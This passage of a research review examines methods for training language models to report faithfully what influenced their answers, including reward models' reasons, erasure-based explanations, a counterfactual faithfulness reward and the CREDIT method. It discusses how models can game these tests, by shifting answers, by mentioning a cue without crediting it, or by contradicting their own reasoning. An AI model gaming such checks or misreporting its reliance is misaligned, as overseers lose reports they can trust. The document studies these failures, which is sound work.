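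Their measure, rationale consistency, is the share of people's reasons that the reward model also gives. GPT-5 splits each person's explanation into separate points. Another language model then matches these with the reward model's points, using each point at most once and scoring each match from 0 to 1. An example's score is the total divided by the number of human points, and the measure averages these scores over all examples. In one example, people preferred the second of two sets of advertisements for an app called Tips. Their four reasons included that the first set never named the app and exceeded the length limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the second set, but o3 matched three of the four points, for a score of 0.75, and o3-mini matched none.

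The training reward is the average precision of the model's list if its verdict is correct, and 0 if the verdict is wrong. Average precision rises as the list contains more of the human points and places them earlier. Adding another point at the end never lowers it, so training does not discourage long lists. The evaluation limits the advantage of longer lists by requiring every model to list the same number of points.

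Rewarding only the verdict lowered consistency from 0.251 to 0.211 on data from the training source, while the combined reward raised it to 0.372. On creative writing, which was outside the training data, the verdict reward lowered consistency from 0.239 to 0.168 and the combined reward raised it to 0.253. The larger model's verdicts were also more accurate with the combined reward than with the verdict reward alone, at 82.0% against 75.7% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, and 87.1% against 84.9% on RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors and a bias towards style.

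These gains show that supervision changed some judgements, but they don't show what the judgements depend on. Rationale consistency measures plausibility, since it compares the model's text with human text. Wang and colleagues report no experiment that removes or changes a cited defect to see whether the verdict changes, and no control with reasons taken from other examples. Better verdicts could come from the stated reasons, from other features of the responses that the model learned to use in training, or from both.

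In a side experiment, they rewarded only the reasons, and the model produced verdicts inconsistent with its own reasoning. The combined reward also requires a correct verdict, but that verdict need not follow from the reasons. A direct test would be to insert the name "Tips" into the first set of advertisements, or edit one of the model's reasons before it reaches a verdict, and measure the change in its preference.

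The paper calls correct verdicts with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". Elsewhere that term usually means that a model behaves well in training so it can pursue other goals later, and a mismatch between two lists of reasons is not evidence of that.

### Explanations built from erasure

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, derived the training explanations from the model's own behaviour. They used Tulu-2, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They measured the comprehensiveness of each word in a text by replacing it with "[REDACTED]", and used the word with the highest value as the explanation.

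They wrote this explanation in three styles. The attribution style names the word, the redaction style repeats the text with the word blacked out, and the counterfactual style replaces the word with one that suits the second most likely label. The training loss covered the explanation but not the label. To score a new explanation, they edited the text as the explanation indicated and counted the explanation as faithful if the model's label changed.

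The table shows the share of faithful explanations and the classification accuracy before and after training in the attribution style. Sentiment140 contains tweets, and AGNews contains news items sorted by topic.

| Model and task | Faithful explanations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, Sentiment140 | 0.120 → 0.300 | 0.737 → 0.804 |
| 7B, SNLI | 0.199 → 0.457 | 0.760 → 0.685 |
| 7B, AGNews | 0.248 → 0.199 | 0.750 → 0.532 |
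| 13B, Sentiment140 | 0.140 → 0.255 | 0.712 → 0.788 |
| 13B, SNLI | 0.177 → 0.299 | 0.814 → 0.653 |
| 13B, AGNews | 0.185 → 0.281 | 0.815 → 0.597 |

The faithfulness score rose in five of the six rows. Training on the correct labels instead of explanations produced little or no gain, so the explanations themselves seem to matter. But the second column shows that the decisions also changed. Doi and colleagues describe the accuracy as not significantly changed, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 22 points on AGNews for both models. Although the loss never acted on the labels, training could still change them because the same parameters produce both labels and explanations.

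The score, like comprehensiveness, also depends on the model's confidence. If the model becomes less certain of its labels, redacting the same word will change them more often, and the explanations will appear more faithful. An explanation can also name the right word and still fail, because redacting even the most influential word often leaves the label unchanged. Among the training explanations for the 7B model on Sentiment140, redacting that word changed the label in only 34% of texts.

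Doi and colleagues tested each model only on its own explanations. A crossed comparison, like the one for hate-speech classifiers, would also run the original model on texts edited according to the trained model's explanations.

### A counterfactual test as the reward

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned a counterfactual test into a reward for reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. They added something to a question and compared the model's answers with and without it. The addition was either a random adjective or adverb, or someone's opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is C". Let I be 1 if the addition changes the answer and M be 1 if the explanation mentions it. The reward is

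r = 1 if I = M, and 0 otherwise

and the evaluation score is the correlation between I and M over a dataset. Always mentioning the addition, or never mentioning it, cannot produce a positive correlation.

Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on inference and social-reasoning questions, then tested both models on held-out questions from the same datasets and on two new datasets.

| Model and addition | Same datasets | New datasets |
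|---|---|---|
| Llama, random word | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Qwen, random word | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen, opinion | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

A model rewarded for passing this kind of test can pass it by changing its explanations or its answers. The next table shows a hypothetical model that answers 100 questions, each with a user's suggestion attached.

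| Behaviour | Answers changed by the suggestion | Suggestions mentioned | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Reports its reliance | 20 | The same 20 | 1.00 |
| Stops relying on suggestions | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always relies on suggestions | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

Only the second row is the intended result. The third may be a welcome change, but the model has learned nothing about reporting. The fourth is worse than the starting point. The correlation is undefined in these last two cases because I and M never vary. In less extreme versions the correlation can be high, so the number of changed answers has to appear next to any such score.

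Cheah and colleagues took precautions against this. In half of their training examples, the addition had changed the initial model's answer, so a model that never mentioned the addition could not earn most of the reward. They applied the training signal only to the explanation, which the model wrote after its answer was fixed, and took the values of I from the initial model, so changing an answer could not directly earn a reward.

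These precautions do not keep the answers from drifting. Doi and colleagues' accuracy figures show that answers drifted under another method that trained only the explanations. Cheah and colleagues did not measure drift, and they describe their evaluation in two ways. In one passage, they use the trained model's current decisions, so part of the gain could come from decisions moving towards the old values of I. In another, they use the original model's decisions, so the explanations may concern answers that the trained model no longer gives.

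The definition of a mention is also generous, because the inserted word only has to appear in the explanation. In one example, inserting "tutorially" changes Llama's answer, and the trained model earns the reward by using the word while discussing the answer options, without suggesting that it affected the choice. Cheah and colleagues checked for wholesale copying from the question and found no significant increase, though explanations became shorter, especially those that didn't mention the inserted word.

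In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with the same reward but without such precautions. They did not balance the examples, they recomputed influence for each new answer, and they let the reward act on the whole response. About 79% of answers did not depend on the suggestion, so a model that never credited it already earned most of the reward. After training, the model still credited a suggestion in only 2% of the cases where the suggestion had affected its answer. Its accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.79 during training, which is consistent with it following wrong suggestions less often. Because their version leaves out parts of the original method, Zhou and colleagues draw no conclusion about that method.

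### Changing only the last line

Zhou and colleagues' main method, CREDIT, uses fine-tuning instead of rewards. The model reasons, answers, and ends with a line that begins "RELIED ON:" and names any supplied information its answer depended on. The researchers then ask the model the same question four more times without the supplied information. A suggestion counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once in the four attempts without it. It counts as not influential if the model rejected it or gave the same answer at least three times without it. The researchers correct the last line to match this result, leave the reasoning and answer unchanged, and fine-tune the model on the full response.

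The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions that the line credits and the share of other suggestions that it does not credit. Guessing gives 0.50. CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86, and two further training seeds gave 0.87 and 0.90. Training with the corrected lines shuffled between examples gave a score of 0.50, so learning the format was not enough. On a larger set of questions, the CREDIT models scored 0.79 to 0.81, while eleven frontier models without this training scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

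A trivial rule that attributes an answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree does nearly as well, scoring 0.76 to 0.89, because models seldom reach a wrong suggested answer on their own. The better evidence therefore comes from answers that agree with the suggestion, where the rule does no better than chance. On those answers, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.77.

Zhou and colleagues also recomputed influence from the trained models' own answers, a check on reliance that the other two studies lack. The table shows results for 500 new questions, before and after training.

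| Model | Right answers spoiled by a wrong suggestion | Wrong answers fixed by a correct suggestion | Influential cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 19% → 18% | 77% → 77% | 21% → 21% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12% → 11% | 73% → 80% | 15% → 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 51% → 40% | 68% → 72% | 54% → 54% |

For Qwen3-8B, this is close to the desired result, with a large change in what the model reports and almost none in how often suggestions sway it. These are overall rates, so changes on individual questions could have cancelled out. In the last column, for example, DeepSeek's total stayed at 54% while the effect of wrong suggestions fell by 11 points. That fall comes from fewer than 100 questions and could be partly chance.

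Changing one part of what a model writes does not change the rest. In another comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to admit the suggestion's influence in its reasoning, which users do not see. The reasoning then scored 0.74, but the final line stayed at 0.50. CREDIT had the opposite side effect. Models often draft the final line while reasoning, and among responses with such a draft, the share whose finished line contradicted it rose from 2% to 26% after training.

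The final line also measures reliance in a narrow sense. If a suggestion strengthens an answer the model would have given anyway, the correct line is "none", even if the suggestion affected the model's internal computation. A good score doesn't require introspection, since a separate classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer predicted influence with an AUC of 0.78, presumably because some questions are harder than others. Adding the model's own line raised the AUC to 0.87, so the line carries additional information.

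### New tasks, styles and cues

If training had taught a general ability to report reliance, that ability should carry over to situations outside the training. Doi and colleagues found the broadest transfer in the attribution style. After being trained to name one word in tweets, the 13B model gained 0.07 on SNLI and 0.04 on AGNews. When allowed to name several words in a tweet, it scored 0.435, up from 0.234 before training. Training in the other two styles did not carry over reliably to new tasks. Training in one style often improved the others, so a model that had learned to name a decisive word could also replace it. But these scores, too, come from models whose decisions may have changed.

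In Cheah and colleagues' experiments, transfer depended on the cue. Training on opinions transferred to new datasets, very well for Qwen and modestly for Llama, while training on random words left the correlation on those datasets near zero. Transfer between the two cues was weak. Cheah and colleagues write that Llama trained on random words reached 0.178 on opinions, but their results table lists that figure for Llama trained on opinions and tested on random words, and only 0.057 for the reverse.

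CREDIT's training covered four kinds of information: user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and another AI's answers. Qwen3-8B also improved on two kinds it had not seen, from 0.51 to 0.75 for an answer tagged in the question's metadata and from 0.68 to 0.79 for a user who claimed expertise. These gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08 with reworded templates. The model hardly improved on notes in the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives the model before the user's question), going from 0.62 to 0.63.

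Narrow training could also make performance worse. After the same model was trained on user suggestions alone, its score for search results fell from 0.72 to 0.53. It had learned to report relying on either "your suggested answer" or nothing. In 63 of 75 validation cases where a search result had determined its answer, it reported relying on none of the information supplied.
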